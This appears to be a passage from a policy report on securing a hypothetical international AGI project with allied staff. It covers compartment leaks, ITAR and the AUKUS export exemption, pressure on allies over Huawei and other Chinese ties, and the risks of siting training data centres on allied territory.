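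A small safety group with access to every compartment could catch such problems, but its members would be the most valuable people in the project for a spy to recruit. The project should accept that risk. At the working rate, ten people would have a 0.3 per cent chance of a leak over three years, which seems low enough to justify having somebody who can see the whole system.

### Signs that a compartment has failed

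A compartment can fail by letting too much out, and security staff may first notice this in ordinary conversation. If an allied data engineer uses the internal name of a training method, or asks a question that makes sense only to someone who knows last week's test results, the engineer has learned something from outside the compartment. This is a leak even if the cause was innocent, such as a careless remark at lunch.

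Access lists are easier to measure. If 50 of the 2,000 staff belong to more than one compartment in the first year and 400 do in the third, the divisions have mostly gone, even if a manager had a good reason for each exception. Security staff can also log in with an allied engineer's permissions and ask the project's AI assistant about other compartments. If it answers any question correctly, the separation has failed. They can repeat this test every week with little effort.

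Compartments can also be too tight. Warning signs include two teams reporting the same bug months apart, engineers waiting weeks for a document, and safety staff learning about a new training method only after the run has started. People in that position often get around the rules, for example through a private chat group or regular walks with a friend from another team. If formal requests for access suddenly fall while the work speeds up, managers should find out how people are getting the information.

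## Writing allied access into export law

Showing an allied engineer one compartment of the project can be a crime even if the project's managers have approved it. American export law covers knowledge as well as hardware, so an email to a colleague in Sydney may count as an export. Since 2024 the United States has relaxed these rules for Britain and Australia, and their exemption is the closest thing to a template for an AGI project with allied staff.

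### What needs a licence

The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which apply to everything on the US Munitions List. That includes technical data, such as instructions for building a weapon, and defence services, such as training a foreign army to use one. Exporting any of this ordinarily requires a licence, even if the recipient is a close ally's defence ministry. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

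Under ITAR, showing technical data to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to every country where that person holds or has held citizenship. An Australian engineer who grew up as an Iranian citizen could therefore be refused access. But permanent residents count as US persons, so these rules would not have kept Linwei Ding or Abdulrahman Alfozan away from controlled data.

The munitions list has no entry for frontier AI models, but it has a catch-all category for classified items not covered elsewhere. Classifying the weights or training methods would therefore probably bring them under ITAR. Commercial models fall under separate Commerce Department rules, and the June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models used those rules. ITAR also exempts some exports by or for US agencies, so a government-run project might not need a licence for every transfer.

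### The exemption for Britain and Australia

In December 2023 Congress told the administration to exempt Britain and Australia from most ITAR licensing, provided that each had export controls comparable to America's and offered a similar exemption in return. The State Department said in April 2024 that it could not yet confirm that the two countries met these conditions. It did so in August, and an interim rule in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, put the exemption into effect on 1 September.

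Britain needed little new law. It issued a general licence for exports to its two partners, and its National Security Act 2023 already punished people who disclosed protected information for a foreign power. Australia had to do more. A 2024 law created three offences, each with a maximum of ten years in prison:

- giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside Australia without a permit;
- passing on controlled Australian goods or technology from one foreign country to another without a permit;
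- providing certain military services to foreigners abroad without a permit.

The law has broad exceptions for Britons, Americans and citizens of some other friendly countries.

eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation* (2026), the online edition of the regulation, sets out the main conditions for a licence-free transfer:

- It must take place to or within the territory of the three countries.
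- Each party must be a registered US person or company, a national government department, or an "authorised user", meaning a British or Australian organisation that the governments have vetted and listed.
- The item must not be on the Excluded Technology List.
- Its value must be below the level at which State has to notify Congress. In 2024 that was $100 million for most items, and the weights of a frontier model could easily be worth more.

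Classified material can move under the exemption, but the usual rules on handling and releasing secrets still apply.

If the ally in the example were Australia, the exemption would suit staff who remained employed by its defence department or an authorised company. Someone the project hired individually would probably still need a licence. This is awkward, because individual recruitment stops the ally's government from choosing who comes.

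### What the exemption has changed

More than 700 British and Australian organisations had become authorised users by 30 December 2025, when State published its final rule in the Federal Register (2025). Australia's government predicted in 2024 that more than 70 per cent of ITAR-controlled exports from the United States to Australia would no longer need a licence. State expects "far fewer" applications, but its rule does not give the number of applications before and after the exemption, so it is harder to tell how many licences the exemption has made unnecessary.

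State checked three months of licence applications for the two countries and found that the exclusion list ruled out the exemption for about 18 per cent of them. It processed these excluded applications in 16.6 days on average. Companies that use the exemption don't apply for licences, so the list affects a smaller share of all transfers. If companies made 600 transfers under the exemption and applied for licences for another 400, the list would have ruled out the exemption for 72 of the 1,000, or about 7 per cent.

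The other 328 applications in this example would have had different causes, such as a recipient who wasn't an authorised user. Some companies may have preferred the system they knew. State had been fast-tracking all applications for the two countries since September 2024, which gave companies less reason to switch. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reported that State now fast-tracks only exports that can't use an exemption.

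Companies told State that enrolment was slow, burdensome and inconsistent across the three countries. They also asked the governments to align their three exclusion lists, but State replied that differences in national law would prevent an exact match. One commenter objected that excluding technical data on submarines and other submersibles would disrupt AUKUS, which is best known for its plan to supply Australia with submarines. State kept the exclusion, saying it still needed to review such transfers to protect critical technologies.

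To comply with ITAR, Australian employers may also have to ask job applicants about their nationality, which can expose the employers to claims under Australian discrimination law, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Defence Industry Recruitment In Australia* (2026).

The final rule added a second exemption, for equipment that supports the three countries' armed forces, but didn't extend the main exemption to more technologies. In May 2026 the three defence ministers promised "expeditious and practical steps" to shorten the exclusion list, according to the Department of War. In September State took some lighter underwater drones off the munitions list and said it would review ITAR's controls on autonomous capabilities (Mondaq, *State Department Issues Two New Rules Amending The ITAR*, 2026). On 1 October it proposed a broader set of amendments, with comments due by 30 November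 (Legal 500, *DDTC Publishes ITAR Omnibus Amendments Proposed Rule*, 2026).

Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official who signed the final rule, told senators that the remaining barriers to AUKUS are a "fishing knot" and that untying it will take new legislation as well as new rules (Defense Daily's *State Dept*).

### AUKUS Pillar II and its AI work

Pillar I of AUKUS covers submarines, and Pillar II covers other advanced military technology, including quantum devices, hypersonic weapons, autonomy and AI, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS advanced capabilities*.

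Some of the AI work has involved sharing models. In a 2023 trial in England, the three countries flew drones that used AI models to look for military vehicles, and they retrained the models during flight and exchanged them with each other. They also agreed to use common algorithms on their patrol aircraft to process data from submarine-hunting buoys. These are narrow systems, and losing one would do far less harm than losing the weights of an AGI.

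The partners didn't announce Pillar II's first "signature project" until May 2026, nearly five years after they founded AUKUS and 21 months after the exemption began. It will develop sensors and other equipment for underwater drones, and the first deliveries are due in 2027. In October the three countries tested uncrewed vessels together off San Diego. Britain had recently fired a torpedo from a large uncrewed submarine, according to the Ministry of Defence's *UK sets pace on new undersea sensors to detect threats*.

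In *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (Australian Strategic Policy Institute, 2026), Bryce Barros argues that Pillar II risks producing activity without consistently giving the armed forces anything they can use. He would start with a shared military problem rather than a technology, and measure how long a solution takes to enter service. Pillar II's slow progress suggests that easing export law isn't enough to make a joint programme work. An AGI project would need to agree on what the 200 staff would do before asking lawyers to clear their access.

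### The Genesis Mission

The United States has made less provision for allies in the Genesis Mission, its main government programme for AI in science. President Trump created the programme by executive order on 24 November 2025. The Energy Department runs it, linking the national laboratories' supercomputers and data so that researchers can use AI on them.

*Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs — Then Locked Allies Out* (Sofi, 2026) points out that all 24 organisations with which the department announced agreements in December 2025 were American, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The order offers only to explore collaboration with international partners "to the extent appropriate". Sofi argues that Britain and Australia will have to build their own computers or rent commercial ones, duplicating work that the three countries could share.

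Sofi proposes offering the allies the same kind of research agreements as American companies. Work on agreed defence priorities would be approved in advance, officials would review exploratory research case by case, and Congress would be told about large allocations of computing time. The agreements would also provide for monitoring, forbid transfers to third parties and set terms for ending them.

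Sofi makes a good case that, by March, American companies had a way to get access to Genesis and allies didn't, though "locked out" is a little strong for an order that doesn't rule out collaboration. Access to Genesis should be easier to grant than access to an AGI project, because an ally could train its own sonar model on American machines without seeing any American model. If Washington won't arrange even that for two of its closest allies, the main obstacle is probably policy rather than export law.

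Allies have security concerns too. Sofi wants technical safeguards to stop the United States from accessing models that Australia trains on classified submarine data. An ally that brought its own secrets to an AGI project could reasonably ask for the same protection.

### What an AGI exemption would need

The AUKUS rules supply most of the parts, but an AGI project would need stricter versions of them.

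| Requirement | AUKUS exemption | AGI project | Sign of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal penalties | The ally has comparable export controls | The ally makes it a crime to pass on model weights or secret training methods | The ally never investigates a breach |
| Named users | Mostly organisations | Individual people, with their accounts and AI agents | People ask colleagues to open files for them |
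| Exclusions | A list of barred technologies | A short list, with a deadline for settling disputes | Most of the allied staff's work still needs licences |
| Audit | Governments vet organisations before listing them | Both governments can inspect a log of every file an allied user opens | The log has gaps, or nobody reads it |
| Withdrawal | Governments remove the user from an online list | The project closes the user's accounts the same day | Former users still receive files |

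The ally's criminal law should be in force before the first transfer. The AUKUS exemption began in September 2024, but Australia didn't enforce its new offences against industry and universities until March 2025. An AGI project could lose its best training methods in a gap that long. The project's secrecy would also make legislation harder, since a parliament can't openly debate penalties for leaking something whose existence is secret. The parliament could instead pass a general law covering the weights and training methods of frontier models.

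Naming organisations rather than individual staff would give too many people access. If each of 700 authorised users gave access to 50 employees, 35,000 people would have it. At the assumed leak rate of 1 in 10,000 per person per year, we would expect 3.5 leaks a year. The 200 named staff would add 0.02 expected leaks a year at that rate, or 0.1 if they were five times as likely to leak.

The Commerce Department already approves recipients by name under a July 2026 rule, which gave the United Arab Emirates wider access to licence exceptions, but only for those recipients (National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026)).

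The AUKUS scheme is vaguer about audits. When a commenter asked whether enrolment involved audits or supply chain reviews, State replied only that the governments vet the users. The scheme's process for withdrawing access is also weak. State didn't agree to a request for public notice of removals, and exporters have to check the user list for changes themselves. An exporter that forgot to check could keep sending files to a company the governments had removed.

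The agreement should also list the reasons for which the United States may withdraw access. The Pentagon's announcement of an AUKUS review in 2025 alarmed people in Britain and Australia, and some feared Washington would use the partnership to make Australia spend more on defence, according to CSIS's *The AUKUS Inflection*. An AGI agreement could let the United States suspend access immediately over a suspected leak but require several months' notice before it does so over a dispute about money or trade.

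### Where the exclusions would swallow the exemption

The exclusion list could make the exemption almost useless even if it named few technologies. Many entries on the AUKUS list cover an item together with the technical data and services "directly related" to it. That phrase may be workable for a missile part, but in an AGI project the training code, the data and the test results all relate directly to the weights, so an entry covering the weights could exclude all of them too.

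Suppose the ally's 200 staff are 40 researchers, 70 engineers and data workers, 40 testers, and 50 people who run power and cooling. The table shows what happens as the list grows, assuming each group needs the information in its row to do its job.

| Added to the exclusion list | Staff who can still work without a licence |
| --- | --- |
| Model weights | 200 |
| Secret training methods | 160 |
| Training code and data | 90 |
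| Test results and the model's answers | 50 |

By the last row, the exemption covers only the power and cooling staff, who needed it least. A single exclusion for "model weights and directly related technical data" could have the same effect. The list should instead name specific compartments and files, and define "directly related" as information that would help someone reproduce the weights or a secret method.

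For a single project, a broad licence covering 200 named people might work better than an exemption. An exemption is most useful when hundreds of companies would otherwise file thousands of applications, but this project has one exporter and a known group of recipients. The main drawback of a licence is that it may need an amendment when the research moves to a new subject. If a researcher needed one amendment a month and each took 16.6 days, some part of that person's work would be on hold more than half the time.

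The project could avoid most of that delay by having an on-site State Department official approve routine amendments within two days. Managers should still track how long allied staff wait for approval.

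## Making an ally's China ties a condition of access

Export law limits what the project can send an ally, but Washington could also set conditions on what the ally does at home. It would most likely require the ally to cut some of its ties with China. An ally that buys Chinese network equipment, accepts Chinese investment or runs joint laboratories with Chinese universities gives Chinese intelligence more ways to reach whatever the project shares.

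The United States has tried this kind of pressure before, over Huawei, a Chinese company that is one of the largest makers of equipment for 5G mobile networks. American officials feared that Beijing could order Huawei to spy on an ally's network or shut it down, which Huawei denies it would do. In 2019 American officials began warning allies that the United States might share less intelligence with them if they used Huawei's equipment.

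### Britain's change of mind

Mike Pompeo, then Secretary of State, gave the warning in London in May 2019. On 28 January 2020 Britain gave Huawei a limited role in its 5G network anyway. It kept "high-risk vendors" out of the network's core and capped their share of the access network, which connects phones to masts, at 35 per cent.

On 15 May 2020 the United States extended its sanctions on Huawei, requiring chipmakers anywhere in the world to get an American licence if they used American tools to make chips Huawei had designed. On 14 July Britain banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and ordered the removal of all Huawei equipment from its 5G networks by the end of 2027, according to the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*.

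Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its reasons. It had thought it could manage the effects of the milder American sanctions of May 2019. But under the new sanctions, Huawei would have to redesign its products around other companies' processors or build chips with untested tools, and either change would probably make the equipment less secure. The sanctions also disabled Britain's main safeguard, a centre in Banbury where specialists had inspected Huawei's products since 2010 under the NCSC's direction. Huawei owned the centre, so it could no longer send the affected designs there.

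This account may be incomplete, because governments don't like to admit that they have given in to pressure. Meyer (2020), in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment*, attributed the ban to pressure from Washington and from many Conservative MPs, 38 of whom had rebelled over Huawei in March. The NCSC's reasoning explains why ministers banned new equipment better than it explains why they ordered old equipment removed. The NCSC's revised strategy still covered 5G equipment already installed, and the agency thought that quickly removing Huawei from all the country's networks would be riskier than leaving it in. Ministers probably had political reasons for going further.

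Still, the intelligence warning was already eight months old when Britain decided to let Huawei in. The sanctions came between that decision and the ban, and they changed the technical advice. The ban was probably due mainly to the sanctions and partly to the rebels in Parliament.

### Germany, Australia and the threat that nobody carried out

In March 2019 the American ambassador in Berlin, Richard Grenell, made the same threat in a letter to Germany's economics minister. He wrote that the United States would not be able to maintain the same level of cooperation if Germany used Huawei or other Chinese equipment in its 5G network, according to *U.S. Tells Germany to Drop Huawei or Face a Cut in Intelligence* (Dobush, 2019). A politician from the governing party replied that Germany didn't need "tips from US ambassadors", DW reported.

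Germany took more than five years to act. In July 2024 its interior ministry (BMI 2024) announced contracts requiring mobile operators to stop using critical Huawei and ZTE components in their core networks by the end of 2026. The operators have until the end of 2029 to replace the two companies' critical network management functions elsewhere in the 5G network. In June 2026 a member of parliament said that nearly 60 per cent of Deutsche Telekom's base stations still used Chinese technology, according to a DW report republished in Taiwan as 聯合新聞網's *德國總理梅爾茨：德國電信網絡中安全戰略為優先考量* (2026).

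The ministry is now preparing restrictions that would cover base stations and could shut both companies out of the German market, according to Yeni Şafak's *Germany to ban Chinese telecom gear from 5G networks*. A spokesperson attributed the restrictions to a "turning point in security policy". Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which showed Germany the danger of relying on Russian gas, is a more plausible cause than a letter sent seven years ago.

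Australia had banned Huawei from 5G in August 2018, before the public threats began. Its signals intelligence agency had concluded that the core of a 5G network could no longer be separated from the rest, so limits like Britain's wouldn't work. Malcolm Turnbull, the prime minister at the time, has said that pressure from the Americans was not the reason for the ban.

No cut in American intelligence sharing with Britain or Germany over Huawei has become public. Canada didn't announce a Huawei ban until May 2022, and it stayed in Five Eyes throughout. Washington may have quietly withheld some reports, but a general cut would also have deprived it of the intelligence it gets in return, and the allies knew that. Carrying out a threat doesn't guarantee success either. Turkey went ahead with buying its Russian air-defence system even though it lost access to the F-35 as a result.

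### Spain's wiretaps and the EU's retreat

Spain is now testing the same threat. In summer 2025 its interior ministry awarded a €12.3 million contract for Huawei to manage the storage of police wiretaps, according to El Español's *El Parlamento Europeo advierte del riesgo para la seguridad estratégica* (2026). The chairmen of the Senate and House intelligence committees, Tom Cotton and Rick Crawford, asked Tulsi Gabbard to review what the United States shared with Spain. That August Spain cancelled a separate €10 million contract for Huawei equipment in its research and university network but kept the wiretap contract.

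Spain says that it bought the storage through European firms and that Huawei handles only a minor, isolated part of the system, according to The Leader's *EU put at risk as Spain Entrusts Sensitive Wiretaps to China* (2026). Nobody has shown publicly that China gained access. If it did, the damage could go well beyond ordinary police work, because Spain's intelligence services use the same system and a Chinese officer might learn which of his agents they were listening to. An AGI project that relied on Spain to catch Chinese spies among its staff would have good reason to ask about this risk.

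In May 2026 the American ambassador to Spain, Benjamin Leon, said he didn't think contracts with companies working with Huawei met the level of security at which the two countries exchange information. But he played down the chance of sanctions, according to The Straits Times' *US envoy warns Spain to be 'very careful' in deepening ties*. The month before, Spain's intelligence service had certified 19 more Huawei products. An election may do more than the warnings have to reduce Spain's use of Huawei. The police units that handle wiretaps expect to drop the company if the government changes, according to Barro (2026), in *El PP auditará si China accedió a escuchas policiales sobre corrupción*.

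The European Union has also found it hard to name China as a threat. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a law covering 18 sectors, which would give mobile operators 36 months to phase out key components from high-risk suppliers, according to Free Malaysia Today's *EU’s plan to phase out high-risk tech draws fire from China’s Huawei* (2026). The proposal would also have let the EU designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks, but EU governments dropped that power in late November for fear of Chinese retaliation, according to Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (2026). They kept the power to ban dangerous equipment from individual companies and have asked for a more flexible deadline than 36 months.

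The fear of retaliation is reasonable. In November 2020, while China was restricting imports of Australian barley and wine, its embassy in Canberra included the Huawei ban in a list of 14 grievances. The Netherlands, one of Forethought's proposed founders, had asked its EU partners to consider possible retaliation, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ΕΕ* (2026), a Greek report that relays Politico. An AGI agreement that required members to declare China a threat would require something EU governments have just refused to do together. They would be more likely to accept a requirement to remove particular equipment from particular buildings.

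### What G42 gave up

The clearest success for an American condition involved a partner state, the UAE. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, is chaired by the country's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed. It wanted advanced American chips for its data centres, but it had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies. American officials pressed it to choose between the two countries. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said it would phase out Chinese hardware because it couldn't work with both sides. Two months later G42 said it had sold its Chinese holdings. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, together with a security agreement that both companies had worked out with their governments.

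G42 gave way in months while Germany took years, mainly because G42 didn't yet have the chips it wanted. Washington could refuse them with little harm to itself, whereas cutting off Britain or Germany would have ended an exchange that benefited both sides. A single company can also replace its equipment faster than a country can.

For an AGI project, this suggests setting the conditions before the ally's 200 staff arrive. The ally can then weigh what it would gain against what complying would require. Once the project depends on the ally, a threat to end the partnership would be as hard to believe as the one in Grenell's letter.

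But G42's sale shows how a condition can fail. Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon, reportedly took over the fund that held G42's Chinese stakes. If so, G42 could truthfully say it had left China even though the people behind it kept much the same interests there.

### What to demand, and how to check it

The project could ask for changes in four areas.

| Demand | How to check | What the check could miss |
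| --- | --- | --- |
| **Equipment:** no Chinese network or storage equipment where the project's people or documents are | Inspect the machines and compare them with purchase records, including subcontractors' records | A few hidden devices, or Chinese parts inside another company's product |
| **Investment:** no Chinese owners of participating companies, and no stakes in Chinese AI or chip firms | Trace ownership up to the person or government in control | A transfer to a sister company, or a stake held in someone else's name |
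| **Research:** participating laboratories suspend joint AI work with Chinese institutions | Read published papers, grant records and visitor logs | Unpublished work and informal advice |
| **Staff:** people declare past Chinese jobs, funding and current contacts | Compare the declarations with the ally's vetting files and travel records | Contacts that people hide |

Equipment is the easiest tie to check if the condition is that an ally has none. Proving that Chinese equipment is safe is much harder. Britain's inspection centre could read Huawei's source code, but for years it struggled to confirm that the software running on British networks came from that code. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021), which supervised the centre, reported progress on this and other specific faults, but no overall improvement during 2020 towards the engineering quality that the NCSC expected. The NCSC blamed the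 faults on poor engineering rather than Chinese state interference, but an attacker can exploit faults of either kind.

Inspectors who only need to find Chinese devices can work from a sample. Suppose the ally's site has 10,000 pieces of network equipment and 100 of them are Chinese. A random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. That would catch careless purchasing, but if a saboteur had hidden only five devices, the same sample would have a 14 per cent chance of including any of them. Inspectors should therefore check every machine that handles the weights or the training code.

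Checks should also extend beyond the main contractor, because Spain's purchase through European firms would have passed a check of only the company named on the contract.

The demand shouldn't cover the ally's whole phone network. Britain gave its operators seven and a half years to remove Huawei from 5G, more than twice the length of the example project. A Chinese-made base station might reveal where an overseer's phone is and whom the overseer calls, but it can't give access to documents on a separate encrypted network. Within weeks, the project could issue secure phones to the 20 overseers and keep all phones out of its buildings.

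Research ties need a narrow rule too. If the ally sends 40 researchers, the project could ask the laboratories that employ them to suspend joint work on training methods with Chinese institutions. A rule covering every university in the allied country would stop much harmless research, and inspectors couldn't monitor compliance. For staff, the condition adds little to good vetting, and it can't stop someone from taking a job in China two years after the project ends.

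All four demands mainly address two of the dangers described at the start, that an adversary will infiltrate the ally and that the ally will pass secrets on. They do nothing about an ally that spies for itself, and an ally that resents the demands may have more reason to spy.

### Security or trade policy?

China said the EU's country clause was trade policy disguised as security, and many people in allied countries suspect the same of American demands, with some evidence. In May 2019 President Trump called Huawei very dangerous and, in the same remarks, said that a trade deal with China might include the company. A government that thought Huawei's equipment could disable an ally's phone network would be unlikely to bargain over it. When G42 gave up Chinese equipment, American companies gained a customer. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, has argued for excluding Chinese suppliers partly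 on trade grounds, because China largely shuts European suppliers out of its own networks.

The commercial explanation fits 5G less well than it fits G42. The suppliers best placed to replace Huawei's base stations are Nokia of Finland, Ericsson of Sweden and Samsung of South Korea. Australia, the first country to ban Huawei, has no large maker of such equipment to protect. A security measure can also be justified even if someone profits from it.

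An ally could test American motives by offering to replace its Chinese equipment with European or Japanese products. If the project's security staff accept them, the condition is probably about security. If American officials insist on American products without naming a specific weakness in the alternatives, the ally would be right to suspect that the condition is meant to boost American sales. The agreement could settle this in advance by listing what members must remove and letting them choose the replacements. It should also apply the same rules to the American companies in the project, some of which have Chinese suppliers and investors.

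## Siting training compute on allied territory

Even if inspectors removed every piece of Chinese equipment from a training site in an allied country, the host government would still control the police, the courts and the power supply around it. The project therefore needs a good reason to train abroad, and a plan for each way the host could gain access to the site or force the project out.

### What a foreign site offers

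The usual reasons for siting training compute on allied territory are power, land, speed and money. Narvik, a port in Arctic Norway, has plenty of hydroelectricity. Infobae's *Cómo un remoto pueblo del Ártico se transformó en epicentro mundial* (2026), which relays reporting from TIME, says the British data-centre company Nscale pays 3 to 4 US cents per unit of electricity there, compared with a European average of 10 cents. If a unit is a kilowatt-hour, a site drawing 200 megawatts around the clock would save about $114 million a year, or $340 million over the example project's three years.

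The saving from cheaper power is small next to the cost of the equipment. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* puts the capital cost of the first 200 megawatts of a planned site in Abu Dhabi at $7.6 billion, and the saving would be less than 5 per cent of that. Cheap power is therefore a weak reason to accept a serious security risk, though a shortage of power at home would be a better one.

Foreign sites aren't obviously faster to build. The sites Epoch AI has tracked take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 gigawatt, and it estimates about 2.6 years for Abu Dhabi. In Texas, SpaceX turned an empty 444-acre plot into a site with several large buildings in 83 days last autumn, according to *83 дня вместо нескольких лет* (2026). The company plans its own 750-megawatt gas plant there, so it won't have to wait for a grid connection. The buildings can't train anything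 until they have chips and power, but the United States doesn't seem to lack land or construction crews.

Gulf states can also offer large investments. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that funds in the region are discussing a share in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. But foreign investors can fund data centres in the United States, as the UAE has already agreed to do as part of its deal for chips.

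### Training a model and running a finished one

A site that only runs a finished model needs the weights and the software that serves answers to users. A training site also has the training code, data and methods. A thief could steal a working model from either site, but could also learn from the training site how to build the next one. The training site is also harder to replace, because a training run stops if it loses its machines, whereas users of a finished model can switch to another data centre.

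The foreign sites American companies have planned seem to be mostly for running models. G42 describes its Abu Dhabi campus as a source of fast answers for users across the region. City AM's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation* describes a British site intended for public services and national security. The ally in the example is offering to host training, which is more sensitive.

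### Stargate in the UAE, Norway and Britain

Stargate is a venture by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to build AI data centres, and OpenAI has used the name for several foreign projects.

| Site | Original plan | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abu Dhabi, UAE | 1 gigawatt within a 5-gigawatt campus, with the first 200 megawatts in 2026 | Under construction |
| Narvik, Norway | 230 megawatts and 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026 | Under construction; Microsoft will rent more than 30,000 chips from 2027 |
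| Several sites in Britain | Up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, perhaps 31,000 later | Paused since April |

Epoch AI expected the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi to be running by December, but its latest satellite image was a year old. In September, Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease there.

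OpenAI now plans to access computers in Norway through Microsoft instead of renting them directly, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*. Fenstad (2026) reported in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* that the builder has contracts for 100 megawatts and aims to finish in 2027.

OpenAI blamed energy costs and regulation for pausing Stargate UK. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* found that nobody had applied for planning permission or started construction at Cobalt Park, the only location the companies had named. *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center* (Collins, 2026) reports that in October Microsoft dropped its plan to use an Nscale site described as Britain's largest data centre because of concerns about its power supply. None of these setbacks involved espionage, so an ally could offer a site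 in good faith and still be unable to provide it on time.

OpenAI says in its published terms for foreign projects that nobody gets access to its models or systems without its direct approval. It promises security built into the hardware and a risk review before each new model goes to a site, and it accepts that some models may be too risky for some places. It also says it wants to keep the most advanced AI infrastructure in America. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps these promises.

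Washington's terms for the UAE are mostly about keeping chips out of China. In March 2026 the State Department tied the country's access to American chips to "demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). G42 has built a compliance system to meet this condition. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reported that its measures were meant to stop chips from reaching China. A system that tracks chips well might do nothing to stop the host's own intelligence service from reading the weights on them.

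### What replaced the diffusion rule

The Biden administration tried to set general rules for foreign sites with its AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which would have required licences worldwide for advanced chips and for the unpublished weights of the most powerful models. Eighteen friendly places, including Britain, Norway and Taiwan, would have had fairly free access to chips, while most other countries, including the UAE, would have faced limits. American companies that used the rule's main approval scheme would have had to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States. Forethought's plan to put half of an international project's data centres abroad would have only just met this requirement.

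The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the rule and promised a replacement (Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025)). In January 2026 the law firm Baker McKenzie noted that the old rule had still not been formally rescinded. In late February the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft replacement that, according to Tom's Hardware, would have made licensing stricter for larger planned clusters. Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March without explanation (Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026)).

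Washington has since relied on deals with particular countries. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) explains the most important one. Since July, UAE government agencies, several American companies and G42 have been able to receive certain advanced chips without a licence. G42 loses this right if it doesn't become a US company by 10 April 2027. Becoming one would give American courts more power over G42, though its buildings would still be in Abu Dhabi. An AGI project that trained abroad would have to negotiate its own terms, because American policy on foreign sites has changed about once a year.

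### Local staff and builders

A data centre needs electricians, cleaners, guards and repair crews, and most of them would be local. In Narvik, Nscale has formed a joint venture with a regional energy group to manage the facilities, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV*.

Builders may be a bigger worry. Infobae reports that up to 1,500 people could work on the Narvik site at the peak of construction. Suppose each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of planting a device in a year, the same as the chance that each member of the example project's staff leaks. The chance that at least one builder does so that year is then 14 per cent. None of them would need to see a secret, so a security officer who thinks mainly about access to documents could overlook them.

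The United States let Soviet workers help build its new embassy in Moscow, and they built listening devices into the structure. Work stopped in 1985, and the United States later rebuilt the top floors with American workers and materials. The Soviet Union was an adversary, but a friendly intelligence service could use the same method in a data center built on its country's territory.

The main safeguard is a US-controlled zone. Americans would build and staff the computer halls, and local people would run the power and cooling from outside. Pine Gap, the satellite station in central Australia, is the best precedent. Australia and the United States agreed in December 1966 to set it up, and hundreds of Australians work there. In the early years American managers kept Australians out of some of the most sensitive areas, but they now hold senior posts, and the Australian government says everything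 there happens with its full knowledge and agreement.

Pine Gap, in Australia, shows that an ally can host secret American equipment for decades, though a successful theft by Australia might never have become public. The best-known leak about Pine Gap's satellites happened in California. Christopher Boyce, a young American who worked in the code room of the contractor TRW, passed satellite secrets to the Soviet Union through a friend. A court convicted him of espionage in 1977. A controlled zone also works only while the host government respects it, because American guards could stop a local worker from snooping but wouldn't fight the local army.

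### Court orders and intelligence laws

A host government can demand access instead of breaking in, if its law allows. In early 2025 the press reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to give it a way into customers' encrypted backups, using a law that forbids companies to reveal such orders. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from Britain. Australia has had similar powers since 2018. Both governments mainly want suspects' messages, but a private operator of an AGI site could receive an order and be forbidden to tell the US government.

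A treaty could give the site immunity from searches. Estonia keeps copies of important government records in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement that protects its servers much as diplomatic law protects an embassy. But such immunity may not settle every legal problem. In 2005 four Christian peace activists broke into Pine Gap, a joint US-Australian intelligence station in Australia. An appeal court overturned their convictions in 2008 because the trial judge had wrongly prevented them from seeking evidence about what the station did. Australia's parliament then changed the law, but even one trial in which defendants could seek such evidence would be a problem for a secret AGI project.

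Encrypted memory is the technical safeguard. Some processors can encrypt data whenever it leaves the chip, so an official who removed the memory couldn't read it. They can also prove to a distant owner which software they are running before the owner sends the keys. In October 2025, however, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from servers with Intel's and AMD's latest protections. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the chipmakers don't claim to protect against. A host government could get that access more easily than almost anyone else, so the project shouldn't rely on encryption without a controlled zone.

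### Expulsion and seizure

An ally can end a hosting arrangement without leaving the alliance. On 7 March 1966 President Charles de Gaulle told President Johnson that France was leaving NATO's integrated military command. France stayed in the alliance but gave American forces until 1 April 1967 to leave. The United States objected that France couldn't end the base agreements alone, but moved tens of thousands of people and hundreds of thousands of tons of supplies out by the deadline.

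The Americans had just under 13 months' notice. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would take about 18 months to build. If the project got the same notice and immediately began building a replacement that took as long, it would lose about five months, most of the seven-month American lead over Chinese models. It would lose less if it could move the chips into an existing building at home.

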